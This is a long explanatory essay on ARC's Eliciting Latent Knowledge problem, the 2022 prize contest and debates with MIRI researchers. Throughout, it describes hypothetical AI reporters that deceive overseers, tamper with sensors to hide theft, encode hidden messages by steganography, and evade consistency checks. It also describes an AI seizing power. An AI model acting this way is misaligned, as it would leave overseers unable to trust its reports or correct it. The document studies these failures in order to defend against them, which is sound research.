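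If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new counterexample. If the breaker wins, the builder has to propose a new strategy, though the builder can often revise the desired reporter first. Both players can leave details vague, as mathematicians often do in proofs, provided they could fill them in if necessary.

The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A model shows that it understands the question if it can predict what people would say about all sorts of hypothetical cases. The clearest sign that it knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. For example, a model might predict that the camera will show a diamond because a convincing fake will be there, and still report that the real diamond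 is in the room.

The problem excludes borderline cases. For example, if someone replaced the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years, it would be unclear whether they had stolen it. The researchers called this restricted problem "narrow" ELK. They had no formal definition of knowledge, so people have to judge whether a model knew something. That could become a serious weakness, but they pointed out that every strategy they had tried so far failed in cases where the answer was clear.

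They defended the Bayes-net case by arguing that it "isn't logically inconsistent or physically impossible", so a strategy must work in it, however unlikely it is. This standard is close to ordinary paranoia as the commenter on *My research methodology* had defined it. But the game as a whole is somewhat more lenient, because the builder can still win by showing that a scenario is implausible.

The main reason to insist on the worst case was that a method might work for AI of roughly human ability but fail soon afterwards. Any method that assumes AI can't outsmart people could fail this way, perhaps with little warning and too little time to replace it, especially if AI progress is fast. The researchers also repeated Christiano's argument that worst-case research may be easier.

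A footnote describes the method as related to Yudkowsky's 2015 "Methodology of foreseeable difficulties", but it doesn't establish that the method came from him. Christiano and colleagues said they were more interested in the daily process of research than in its underlying philosophy. They were also more open to strange counterexamples, and did not claim that aligning powerful AI requires their method.

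### Better training data

The simple strategy failed because every label came from someone watching the video, so in the next three proposals, the builder tries to get labels from someone who knows more.

In the first of these proposals, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the case. Suppose the vault's camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nothing happened. The direct translator answers correctly in this case, but a reporter that imitates the observer does not.

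The breaker responds with a more thorough human simulator, which makes the best inferences it can within the human Bayes net. This reporter effectively imitates an observer who checks all 100 vulnerabilities, so it finds number 9. It misses tampering by the human operator only when the predictor also misses it, and then the direct translator would be wrong too. But the AI might later corrupt the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The reporter would not reveal that attack, because nothing in the human Bayes net represents it.

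The builder then tries to expand what people know by having AI assistants help them do science, which here means any way of improving their understanding, from reading books to running experiments. The operator could use this new knowledge to devise attacks that the original human Bayes net can't explain. The assistants might also be misaligned, but Christiano and colleagues assumed that methods such as amplification and debate prevent this, and that the assistants honestly describe whatever they discover.

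The strategy still fails if gradient descent acquires some knowledge more efficiently than science does. The report's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might take much less computation than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK has to be competitive, so it can use only a little more computation than training the unaligned system does. Within that limit, people and their assistants might never acquire all of the predictor's knowledge. The human simulator would then rely on the best picture of the world that they could develop, and would miss any attack that depends on something outside that picture.

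Christiano had made a similar argument in *Inaccessible information*. The breaker grants everything that critics of amplification disputed in 2018, and amplification still doesn't solve the problem. But the counterexample relies on the claim that science might take much more resources than gradient descent, which nobody had proved. A builder could defeat it by showing that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can, with similar resources.

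In the third proposal, people adopt the best Bayes net that gradient descent can find. Imitative generalization is one way to search for it. Ideally the new net would add facts about transistors and leave ordinary concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" intact. But it might have no variables for these concepts, which is the difficulty Christiano had already found with imitative generalization.

Even so, people would have the net and could study how it makes its predictions. The researchers compared this to aliens giving humanity the code of a simulation that contains us, along with a program that turns it into video. Discovering the code might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching its parts to familiar objects might take only a few, and the right match might seem obvious once someone found it. But the researchers wanted to describe how people would recognize the right match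 for any net the breaker might propose, and they couldn't. The builder still had to find a reporter, and had no training data that would reliably separate the good one from the bad one.

### Penalizing the human simulator

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, developers might still choose between them by how they compute those answers. They can add a penalty, known as a regularizer, to what training minimizes:

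total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. With perfect labels the question-answering losses are equal, so training prefers the reporter with the smaller penalty. In the invented example above, the penalty would also have to outweigh the direct translator's 100 apparent mistakes.

Penalizing complexity might favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. But the translator may lose this advantage as the predictor grows, because the translation can become more complicated without obvious limit while the human model stays the same size.

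The report makes this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor keeps track of every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of objects, including one that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The human simulator only has to store how people expect the objects to behave, so its length grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler.

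**Computation time.** The human simulator has to reason through the entire human Bayes net to answer even one question, whereas the translator might just look up the answer. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking up the answer could mean consulting a huge number of them. The translator's one lasting advantage is that it can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. This matters only if the training questions make the human simulator do a lot of extra work, and they may not. Deciphering an encrypted message, for example, is extremely hard, but both reporters might fail at it. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, and could not rule out a clever set of questions that would make the penalty on computation time work.

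A reporter is suspicious if it depends on downstream variables such as the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips long afterwards. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed the rip, because its answer depends on whether a viewer will notice anything. Developers could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation behind each variable it reads, as well as for its own.

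The breaker replies that one can sometimes tell what people will believe before one can tell what is true. For example, a very competent robber might first tamper with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, it is still uncertain whether there will be a theft, but certain that people won't see one. A bad reporter could save time by stopping when it finds an argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the reporter may learn it, and it will then report that the diamond is safe.

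**Working with too many predictors.** A direct translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor and produces gibberish if the predictor's internal variables change. The human simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it works with many predictors. Developers could penalize a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. But a human simulator could memorize its own predictor, check a random part of it before each answer, and give a nonsense answer if the part doesn't match. It would then work with only one predictor. Memorizing the predictor is easy if a short set of rules describes it, as the laws of physics describe a huge number of atoms.

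**Inconsistency.** All the penalties so far look at one case at a time. Developers might instead compare a reporter's answers across many cases. For instance, it would be a warning sign if the reporter mentioned tampering in a case where people could easily see it but not in an almost identical case where they couldn't.

The report also gives a subtler example in which, in some set of situations, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. The AI sometimes accesses one memory location repeatedly, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera. This raises the chance of tampering to 49%, and the predictor's calculations reflect that. People can see the memory access but don't know what it means, so they still think the chance is 1%.

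When there is such a memory access, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the human simulator gives each a probability of 25%. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the video, whereas independent events with these probabilities would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator instead gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defence 1%, and its answers don't show this negative correlation. Developers could therefore penalize the correlation as a sign that the reporter is imitating human inference.

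A bad reporter could respond by searching for correlations of this kind and adjusting its answers to hide them. It would have to identify where human expectations are wrong, but a model much smaller than the predictor might be enough for that. If the human Bayes net has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might reveal many of the same human errors as the predictor. The bad reporter could run this smaller model many times and still use less computation than the direct translator.

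Christiano and colleagues called their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". They compared the checks to a result in complexity theory, where a weak verifier can check many more claims by questioning two powerful provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. The two provers must give consistent answers without knowing what the other has been asked. A bad reporter might be in a similar position if it didn't know which other cases its answers would have to fit. Honest answers might then take the least computation.

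None of these penalties works in the worst case, but the researchers expected them to be useful in practice. If they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different penalties and different data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter mentioned tampering. A reporter that fails will most likely fail by imitating people, so they would take seriously any alarm that a person would not have raised. This reasoning fails if developers train the reporters to say alarming things or to disagree with each other for the sake of disagreeing.

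The researchers were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, though this approach was also among the vaguest. People expect that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. A direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor contains some structure that links the two facts, such as a strong connection between two neurons. A human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story people would find consistent. If developers could trace the reason for a reporter's consistency, they might be able to tell the two apart. The researchers did not yet know how to define such a reason or exactly what they would do with one.

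### Ontology identification and its origins at MIRI

The report treats ontology identification, the problem of matching concepts, as the special case of ELK in which the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one. The main challenge is then to find the correspondence. The researchers didn't think a mismatch as clean as the one in Christiano's atom example was very likely. An AI might instead predict society from alien principles that don't involve what individual people believe or want. They worried most about reasoning so messy that people would not recognize its parts as concepts.

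The ELK report left open whether ontology identification made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. Much of the rest might come from predictors that train or run other models internally, because those inner models could have hidden knowledge of their own. The researchers had only rough ideas for handling this and preferred to work on the simpler case first.

When ARC announced the report, it called the core difficulty closely related to ontology identification. In an appendix on related work, Christiano and colleagues wrote that readers who consider ELK important should give "significant epistemic credit" to researchers at MIRI, who were interested in the problem long before ARC. They had considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification", but after discussions with other researchers, including some at MIRI, they decided that the difference in focus justified a new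 name.

One of the earlier texts they cite is Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, which introduces the subject with Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer, a hypothetical program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given practically unlimited computing power. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) explained that he chose diamond because it has a crisp definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If nobody can specify even this program, the complexity of human values can't be the only reason alignment is hard. Yudkowsky called a simplified version of the task "a central illustration for the difficulty of ontology identification".

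The Arbital page explains the difficulty using AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable explanation of what it senses. The explanation that predicts best might contain an atom-by-atom model of the world, but programmers would not know where in that model to look for diamonds. They could instead reward AIXI for pictures of diamonds, but it would then arrange for something to take over its webcam and show it pictures, which is essentially what goes wrong in the SmartVault.

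In another of the page's examples, programmers build an AI that can only represent worlds made of indivisible atoms, and tell it to count carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. When experiments reveal protons and quantum effects, it can't conclude that carbon atoms have parts. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the supposed world outside the simulation and ignores the ones in ours.

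The page suggests a toy version of the problem in which an agent learns a type of Bayes net and a program has to find the right objects inside it. One possible approach is to identify diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. An unsigned commenter on the page calls diamond maximization misleading because it tempts people to specify a model of the world by hand, which the commenter considers an obvious dead end. ARC's version avoids this objection because gradient descent produces the model and nobody assumes in advance what it contains.

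Yudkowsky had also described something very like the human simulator. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, people train an AI to recognize strawberries. One user puts a strawberry on a pedestal, and a second user sees it and presses a button to label it. The label is supposed to refer to the strawberry, but it comes directly from the second user's button press, so an AI that predicts the labels as well as possible will model that user. Christiano and colleagues considered this essentially the same counterexample as their own, but they thought Yudkowsky was more concerned with labelling errors and with the predictor's existing knowledge of people. They focused on the possibility that a model of a human is easier to learn than the translation.

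The researchers tried one of the older solutions on their own example. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, the earliest account of the problem they knew of, proposes matching states in two models according to how similarly they behave. Suppose the diamond is gone but a hacked camera makes everything look normal. The method would match this situation to one in which everything really is normal, because that match exactly reproduces what people would expect to see. The researchers did not think this would surprise the paper's author, who had not claimed a worst-case solution.

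ARC's problem is narrower than MIRI's in some ways. Earlier discussions often asked how an agent should reinterpret its goals when its picture of the world changes, including in strange borderline cases. ARC asked for honest answers to simple questions about a model trained by gradient descent. It also assumed less about whether such a model contains anything people would recognize as a picture of the world. ARC described its contribution as a more precise discussion of the problem, possible approaches to it, and why it seems hard.

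All this strengthens the case that MIRI influenced the problems Christiano worked on. He knew about the diamond maximizer. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, he called it a good example to have at hand, though he doubted that it was much easier than the real problem. But he and his coauthors don't explain why the SmartVault guards a diamond, and although they credit an earlier idea, they don't say that they got theirs from it. They say that Christiano came to ontology identification through his own research. He began by worrying that gradient descent might produce an agent that competently pursues its own goals, and considered using imitative generalization to learn what such an agent knows without training the agent. Ontology identification was the most obvious obstacle to this approach. His familiarity with MIRI's work may have helped him recognize it.

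### What a solution would achieve

Christiano and colleagues thought ELK might contain much of the difficulty of alignment. They imagined an AI called Cakey, whose developers reward it for baking delicious cakes. Once it is intelligent enough, Cakey seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes the top score forever. The researchers hoped to learn what Cakey would know without training it. A solution to ELK would connect that knowledge to things people care about, such as whether anyone is still alive. People could then score possible futures with help from AI assistants, and developers could train a new AI on the scores.

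The people doing the scoring could ask simple questions about the next 24 hours, such as whether they would be safe and fed, rather than judge the distant future. They would then choose which future version of themselves to trust with later decisions. That version would choose another, and so on. The researchers therefore thought that honest answers to simple questions might be enough. They had not worked out the plan in detail, and they acknowledged that an AI trained this way might still behave well only during training. They hoped that the techniques needed for ELK would help with that too, since both problems require developers to favour an honest model over a dishonest one with the same training loss.

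ELK leaves out several subjects that alignment theorists had studied, including decision theory, the complexity of human values and the meaning of corrigibility. The researchers expected some of these to come up again in work on ELK, but thought they would be easier to handle once a concrete problem required an answer. Christiano had made the same argument to Yudkowsky in 2018.

The researchers were optimistic about progress. They had first thought that the core problem was finding any training objective that favors the direct translator. Several of their ideas now seemed to handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and they were no longer sure there was a single fundamental obstacle. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano was more cautious. He gave perhaps a 50%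 chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance that major progress would qualitatively change the picture within a year.

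## The ELK prize contest of early 2022

In January and February 2022 ARC invited the public to act as builders in the ELK game. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy and set a deadline of 15 February.

Entrants could win prizes without solving ELK. A strategy earned $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had published, so that a breaker would have to add something new to the test case to defeat it. ARC offered $50,000 for a strategy it had not considered, if the strategy seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas it had already had, and for proposals that came with new counterexamples or clarified part of the problem. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish a counterexample that later entrants would also have to handle.

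ARC received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. In the first round, which covered 30 proposals sent before 14 January, ARC gave out $70,000, including $20,000 to Sam Marks, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC would also have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board.

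### The case every entry had to handle

ARC listed nine features of a hard case. A strategy had to work when all nine were present, unless the entrant could show that some were impossible or contradicted each other. Several came from the ELK report, and others concerned tampering. The predictor might predict tampering that looks innocent to people and that no later action would reveal.

ARC had developed some of these features in reply to early proposals by David Dalrymple, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell, which it discussed in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. One idea was to install extra cameras whose footage the predictor would not have to forecast, and to show that footage to the people who label the training cases. ARC replied that a better human simulator could predict the footage from all the cameras and then predict what a person who saw all of it would conclude.

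Another idea was to have a second AI design an experiment that would expose any tampering. But the AI might tamper with the vault during the experiment and so produce false evidence. Developers could instead treat a vault as suspicious only if the AI can produce evidence of tampering quickly. ARC's counterexample supposes that tampering for 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo and expose. Tampering that lasted 200 steps then takes 10 steps to expose, so it stands out. Tampering that lasted 1,100 steps takes 100, about as many as it takes to tamper with an untouched vault. Tampering that lasted longer takes even more steps to expose, so the most heavily tampered vaults look safer than untouched ones.

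Developers might also try to detect hidden tampering by its resemblance to visible tampering, since the two might begin with the same steps. ARC imagined an AI that first installs a device to cut off the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing one action to make the tampering visible would stop the tampering, so developers would have no visible version to compare with the hidden one.

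These stories are far-fetched, but ARC claimed only that such failures are possible, and left the builder to show that they couldn't happen. It also told entrants that better training data probably wouldn't be enough and that they would probably have to "open up the black box" by scoring the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

### Reporters that help another AI

The most popular winning strategy was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI. In the usual version, the second AI uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes. The better it guesses, the more reward the reporter gets. A direct translator's answers should help more than a human simulator's, which add little to what the second AI could learn from the video.

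However, a reporter could hide a message in its answers (steganography). It could vary its wording without changing the meaning, or answer arbitrarily where people don't know the truth. Arbitrary answers can carry more information than honest ones. If the true answer to a question is "yes" 90% of the time, an honest answer conveys about 0.47 bits on average, while a reporter free to say either can convey a full bit. ARC thought such channels were essentially always available, so it gave only honorable mentions to strategies that steganography defeated.

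Winning entries tried to close these channels by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. In *ELK contest submission*, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar proposed penalizing long or unpredictable answers and training another network to detect answers that don't sound human. They recognized that restricting the answers could make the system less competitive, though perhaps only slightly if a short summary of the situation were enough to make good predictions.

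ARC's counterexample to these repairs required a more elaborate reporter. Many possible worlds fit the same video, and the reporter could describe a believable one whose details encode the message. It might, for example, make up events on the far side of the moon, which nothing else in its answers would contradict. Developers could avoid irrelevant questions like that, but whenever tampering is possible, the video also fails to settle many relevant facts. ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this efficiently, so the counterexample had to assume it could. ARC awarded prizes to the strategies that forced it to make this extra pessimistic assumption.

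### Reporters trained in sequence

Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel won prizes for proposing to build up to the powerful predictor gradually. Developers would train a series of predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each slightly more capable than the last, and a reporter for each, R₁, R₂, …, R_N. They would penalize the complexity of the change from each reporter to the next, but not the complexity of the final reporter.

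For a simple enough predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, so R₁ has a good chance of being honest. Switching from a direct translator to a human simulator always adds at least some fixed amount of complexity, because the reporter has to acquire a model of human reasoning. If M_k and M_{k+1} are similar enough, updating the translator should add less, so training would favor the honest update at every step. Iterated amplification relied on a similar induction, in which each round had to preserve alignment.

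ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely new way of thinking. In the Game of Life, one predictor might track individual cells and another might track the objects that cells form. A predictor could move smoothly between the two by averaging their forecasts:

(1 − w) × P_cells + w × P_objects,

with w starting at 0 and rising slowly. The forecasts change gradually, but the direct translator needs a whole second dictionary as soon as w is above 0. If that dictionary is more complicated than a model of a human, it is cheaper to add a human simulator for the new part. The resulting reporter would translate some of the predictor's knowledge honestly and imitate people about the rest.

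A builder might answer that the predictor would develop its own way to convert between cells and objects, which the reporter could use. ARC replied that the predictor might gain more by improving the new method until it replaces the old one. This claim about what training favours is plausible, but nobody had tested it. In *ELK Shard Theory*, Mini and Bousfield later tried to extend the strategy with ideas about how an AI's values form during training, hoping to keep the reporters honest as they grow.

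### Other strategies and how they fail

Marks won his prize for requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a robber hides a theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time with each later attempt. By the tenth, the screen goes up in about two milliseconds, between two video frames. A direct translator would describe the ninth and tenth attempts almost identically, whereas a human simulator would switch from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe. Developers could penalize such jumps when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

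Several winners proposed restricting how much of the predictor a reporter can read. If the reporter can choose what to read, this fails for almost the same reason as the ELK report's penalty on using downstream variables. If developers choose what it reads, the predictor may store each fact somewhere they can't anticipate, and even an honest reporter would then miss it.

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, proposed testing a reporter by intervening on the predictor. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches one answer, such as from "the diamond is safe" to "the diamond is gone". They would then recompute everything that depends on the change and check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A bad reporter could defeat the test by monitoring one small part of the state. The smallest change would then be to write a coded description of the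 imagined situation into that part, and the reporter would describe what a person would expect in that situation.

Other entrants wanted the predictor to hand part of its work to a helper AI that reasons in human concepts. They hoped the predictor would have to describe the world honestly to get useful help. ARC answered that the predictor could instead describe an imaginary computer in the corner of the room, running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The helper AI would do the calculation to work out what happens next, and its picture of the room would have almost nothing to do with reality.

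Some entries tried to detect the model of human reasoning inside a human simulator. ARC replied that training could produce a scrambled version that nobody can adapt to any other purpose. It cited indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works. A commenter objected that the technique is wildly impractical. In 2017, obfuscating a simple function of 32 inputs took more than 23 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte program. ARC answered that obfuscation multiplies the computation required only by a constant, while the gap between imitating people and translating honestly can be arbitrarily large. The commenter accepted this as a worst-case counterexample but still expected that, in practice, people trying to interpret the network would succeed.

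### What the search could establish

ARC sorted about 90% of the submissions into families and gave a counterexample for each. It had already considered most of the approaches and was surprised by the amount of overlap. This is some evidence that ARC had not missed an easy solution, but it is weaker than 197 independent attempts would be, because the entrants started from the same report, list of failures and advice about where to look.

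The prizes are a rough measure of quality. ARC acknowledged making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It warned that some interesting ideas had not won anything.

One prizewinner thought that another of their proposals had no known counterexample. Most strategies train a reporter to go from the predictor's internal state, z, to an answer A. This proposal trains a model in the opposite direction, to generate the state from a question Q and its answer. It then finds the answer with Bayes' rule:

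P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A).

The system therefore favors an answer that makes the predictor's actual state likely. The entrant argued that hidden messages would not help, because the model scores best when it matches the true distribution of states. Going from "a diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond should also take less computation than working out every world in which a person would say "a diamond".

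ARC had grouped this proposal with the strategies that steganography defeats, but it turned out in the comments that ARC had been looking at a different submission by the same person. ARC then agreed that the idea seemed more promising than those strategies. It suspected that a version of its argument about predicting human beliefs before the truth would still work, but had not yet formally written out the counterexample. So the proposal had not passed the test, but nobody had clearly broken it either. If ARC had not thought of that possible counterexample, the proposal would have looked like a solution whether or not it was one.

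A proof can cover strategies that nobody has thought of. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams, graphs of how the variables in an environment, an AI's decisions and its rewards affect one another. They assume that an evaluator rewards answers it believes are true, and that the evaluator is always right in training but wrong in some other situation. They also assume that the training strategy has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training. They prove that such a strategy may produce an agent that gives the answer the evaluator would believe instead of its own honest answer.

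This resembles the tie between two reporters in the ELK report, but the theorem applies to every strategy that meets the assumptions. It supports ARC's advice to look inside the model. It doesn't rule out strategies that also penalize how a reporter computes its answers, as several winning entries did, and it gives no estimate of how likely a dishonest agent is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers reason in terms of the same variables, which excludes the mismatch in concepts behind all of ARC's counterexamples.

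After the contest, ARC thought it had mostly ruled out solving the problem with a "simple trick" but had not found any fundamental obstacle. It put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three. Christiano had estimated about 50% in December, though both figures were loose guesses. One commenter thought the worst-case standard itself was the mistake. Training data never fully determines what a model learns, so a solution has to assume something about the model's structure, and the commenter argued that no such assumption can hold for every possible model.

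### Recruits and newcomers

The contest's other purpose was mostly to find people ARC might hire, as Karnofsky explained in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. Christiano and Mark Xu were then ARC's only staff. ARC also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and offered to answer basic questions and give feedback on rough outlines. One unsuccessful entrant reported spending a lot of time on approaches that seemed to lead nowhere, but learning some basics of modern machine learning.

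A participant who entered soon after moving to Berkeley later reviewed the contest's effect on newcomers there. The participant got most of the value from seeing proposals and counterexamples worked through in detail. ELK became a main topic of conversation among junior researchers in January and February 2022, and people held weekend retreats to work on it. The participant invited a friend to Berkeley to work on ELK, and the friend stayed in the field and later became a research resident at Anthropic. The participant guessed that at least 100 people, and quite plausibly more than 500, had engaged with ELK.

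The same reviewer sympathized with the worry that so much shared attention had reduced independent thinking. Many newcomers could not tell whether ELK was supposed to be the whole alignment problem, or how anyone would safely obtain the powerful predictor. The reviewer also found ARC's case for worst-case research unconvincing and preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster. The reviewer wanted to know what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI within two years and still had no worst-case solution. Christiano and colleagues had partly answered this with their plan for combining many imperfect reporters.

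## How MIRI researchers responded to ELK

MIRI's researchers disagreed about ELK. Yudkowsky and Soares thought it left out the hardest part of alignment, while Abram Demski and Evan Hubinger spent part of early 2022 working on it. Soares gave the most detailed criticism, and Christiano answered it at length in the comments.

### Yudkowsky's remarks of April and June 2022

On 1 April 2022, six weeks after the contest closed, Yudkowsky published a post proposing that people give up on survival and help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He wrote that Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" had no chance of working in real life before DeepMind destroyed the world. According to a later comment that he and Soares endorsed, only the title and the answer to one question were April Fools' jokes, so the remark about Christiano was apparently serious.

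Yudkowsky's remark is partly a claim about how little time was left, and in it he doesn't explain which schemes he meant or why they would fail. He also said that MIRI had not solved alignment but at least knew it. He was already pessimistic when the ELK report came out. MIRI's 2024 account of its change of strategy quotes him as writing in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

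A reader who quoted the remark tried to explain it by describing the ELK report as a rabbit hole of caveats and asking how trusting a reporter's answer differs from trusting the AI not to deceive people in the first place. But ARC was looking for a way to train a reporter that deserves trust, and didn't ask anyone to trust it in advance. Someone replied that much of the report explains why simple strategies fail, and that ELK is largely an attempt to overcome the limits of amplification and debate.

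In June Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. It begins with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that played Go against itself for roughly a day and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Yudkowsky concludes that neither human ability nor human learning speed will limit artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also argues that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. ARC had made similar assumptions in the ELK report about how much a predictor might know and how suddenly a method might fail.

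Christiano published a reply later that month. Yudkowsky had suggested that nobody else could have written such a list, and that this showed how few people were likely to contribute. Christiano answered that the ELK report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. About half of the ten overlap with that list, and he thought the other half were, if anything, more important because they had more to do with the core problems of realistic alignment strategies.

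These counts are rough, because people may divide the same difficulties differently and Christiano was judging the severity of his own examples. Still, they make it hard to claim that ARC had overlooked the dangers in general. A month later, Soares made the narrower claim that ELK failed to address one particular danger.

### The sharp left turn

In July 2022 Soares published a post arguing that various alignment plans miss the hard parts of the problem. He assessed whether each of about a dozen plans would help with what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI's capabilities start to generalize far beyond the situations it was trained on, but its alignment does not.

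Soares expects this because he thinks many of an AI's gains in ability will come from somewhere other than training. Much of what people can do today comes from culture and textbooks rather than from natural selection. An AI might similarly reach a point where each improvement makes the next one easier. No similar process would correct its goals, so it would become much more capable without becoming better aligned. Like Yudkowsky, he drew an analogy with evolution, and he pointed to the invention of birth control.

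Soares complained mostly about neglect. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update quotes an earlier post in which he denies that he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult technically. He thought it was a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps somewhat trickier than most. In the July post, he compared alignment research to a field full of contingency plans with nobody working on Plan A.

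Soares returned to Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer to illustrate what a solution would have to do. Developers could train an AI to make diamond-like things in many environments, but he expected it to do something else after the sharp left turn. He would regard a way to reliably keep it making diamonds as an enormous advance.

Soares thought that a truthful AI would be much harder to build than a diamond maximizer. Diamond is easy to define, whereas a definition of truthfulness has to cover what the operators believe and which translations of the AI's alien concepts would count as manipulating them. He made this argument against a different proposal, but it applies to ELK too, because a reporter has to be truthful. ARC had made truth easier to define by excluding borderline cases, but that doesn't ensure that a reporter keeps telling the truth as the AI changes.

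### The plan Soares criticized

Soares wrote most of his post as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers. In the ELK dialogue he spoke with an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano had been on vacation when Soares last tried to understand the idea. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of the proposals, and he had not shown most of the dialogues to the people in them.

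In his version of the plan, developers train a reporter, which he calls an "ELK head", alongside an AI that is developing into an AGI. The reporter warns them as soon as the AI begins to contemplate deception. A third system then uses this information to elicit the bad behaviour during training, so that gradient descent can remove it. The imaginary Greenblatt argues that this is a modest requirement, because if an optimization process can create an intelligent system, a closely related process should be able to find a decoder for it.

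In the simpler SmartVault plan, people use the reporter's answers to reject dangerous plans and don't try to train the deception out of the predictor. An objection to the correction step in Soares's version therefore doesn't necessarily count against ELK. But most of his objections concern the reporter itself, and Christiano answered them as such.

### Capabilities that gradient descent did not produce

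Soares first objects that an AI's latest abilities may not have come from gradient descent. If they came from something more like human culture, developers might not be able to correct the AI by exposing its bad behaviour to training, at least not easily or quickly.

Christiano replied that he often thinks about other places capabilities could come from, and he described four. He thinks some pose real problems, but that none fundamentally changes the task or defeats ARC's approach.

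The trained model might run its own search, such as for hypotheses that fit its data or policies that work well. Christiano considered aligning this search very similar to aligning gradient descent, except that developers can't apply their method directly to a search inside the model, so they have to get gradient descent to learn an aligned one. Training has to reward the aligned search, and the aligned search has to be almost as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He tentatively thought that ARC's approaches to ontology identification would meet the first condition if they worked at all. He found the second hard to discuss without a clearer alignment scheme. The inner search might use a method other than gradient descent, but he considered gradient descent one of the hardest search methods to align, and ARC tried not to rely on its particular details.

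Something like natural selection might also happen inside the model. Patterns of thought that gain influence could come to dominate its behaviour, even if the model never predicted that they would work well. Christiano thought this might be trickier, because whatever is doing the optimizing has less control over it. He compared it to ideas that spread through a society and come to overpower what its members are trying to do. In an extreme case, a large enough network might be catastrophically misaligned before any training, because some patterns of activity outcompete others in a single pass.

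He hoped that the approach to inner searches might carry over to this problem, or that developers might run a deliberate search powerful enough to make the accidental selection irrelevant. The deliberate search would have to capture whatever makes the selection effective, which seemed tough to him but not obviously impossible. He thought a larger ARC would already be working on this problem, but for the time being he gave it low priority because it was remote from existing systems and unlikely to be the simplest place where ARC's approach gets stuck.

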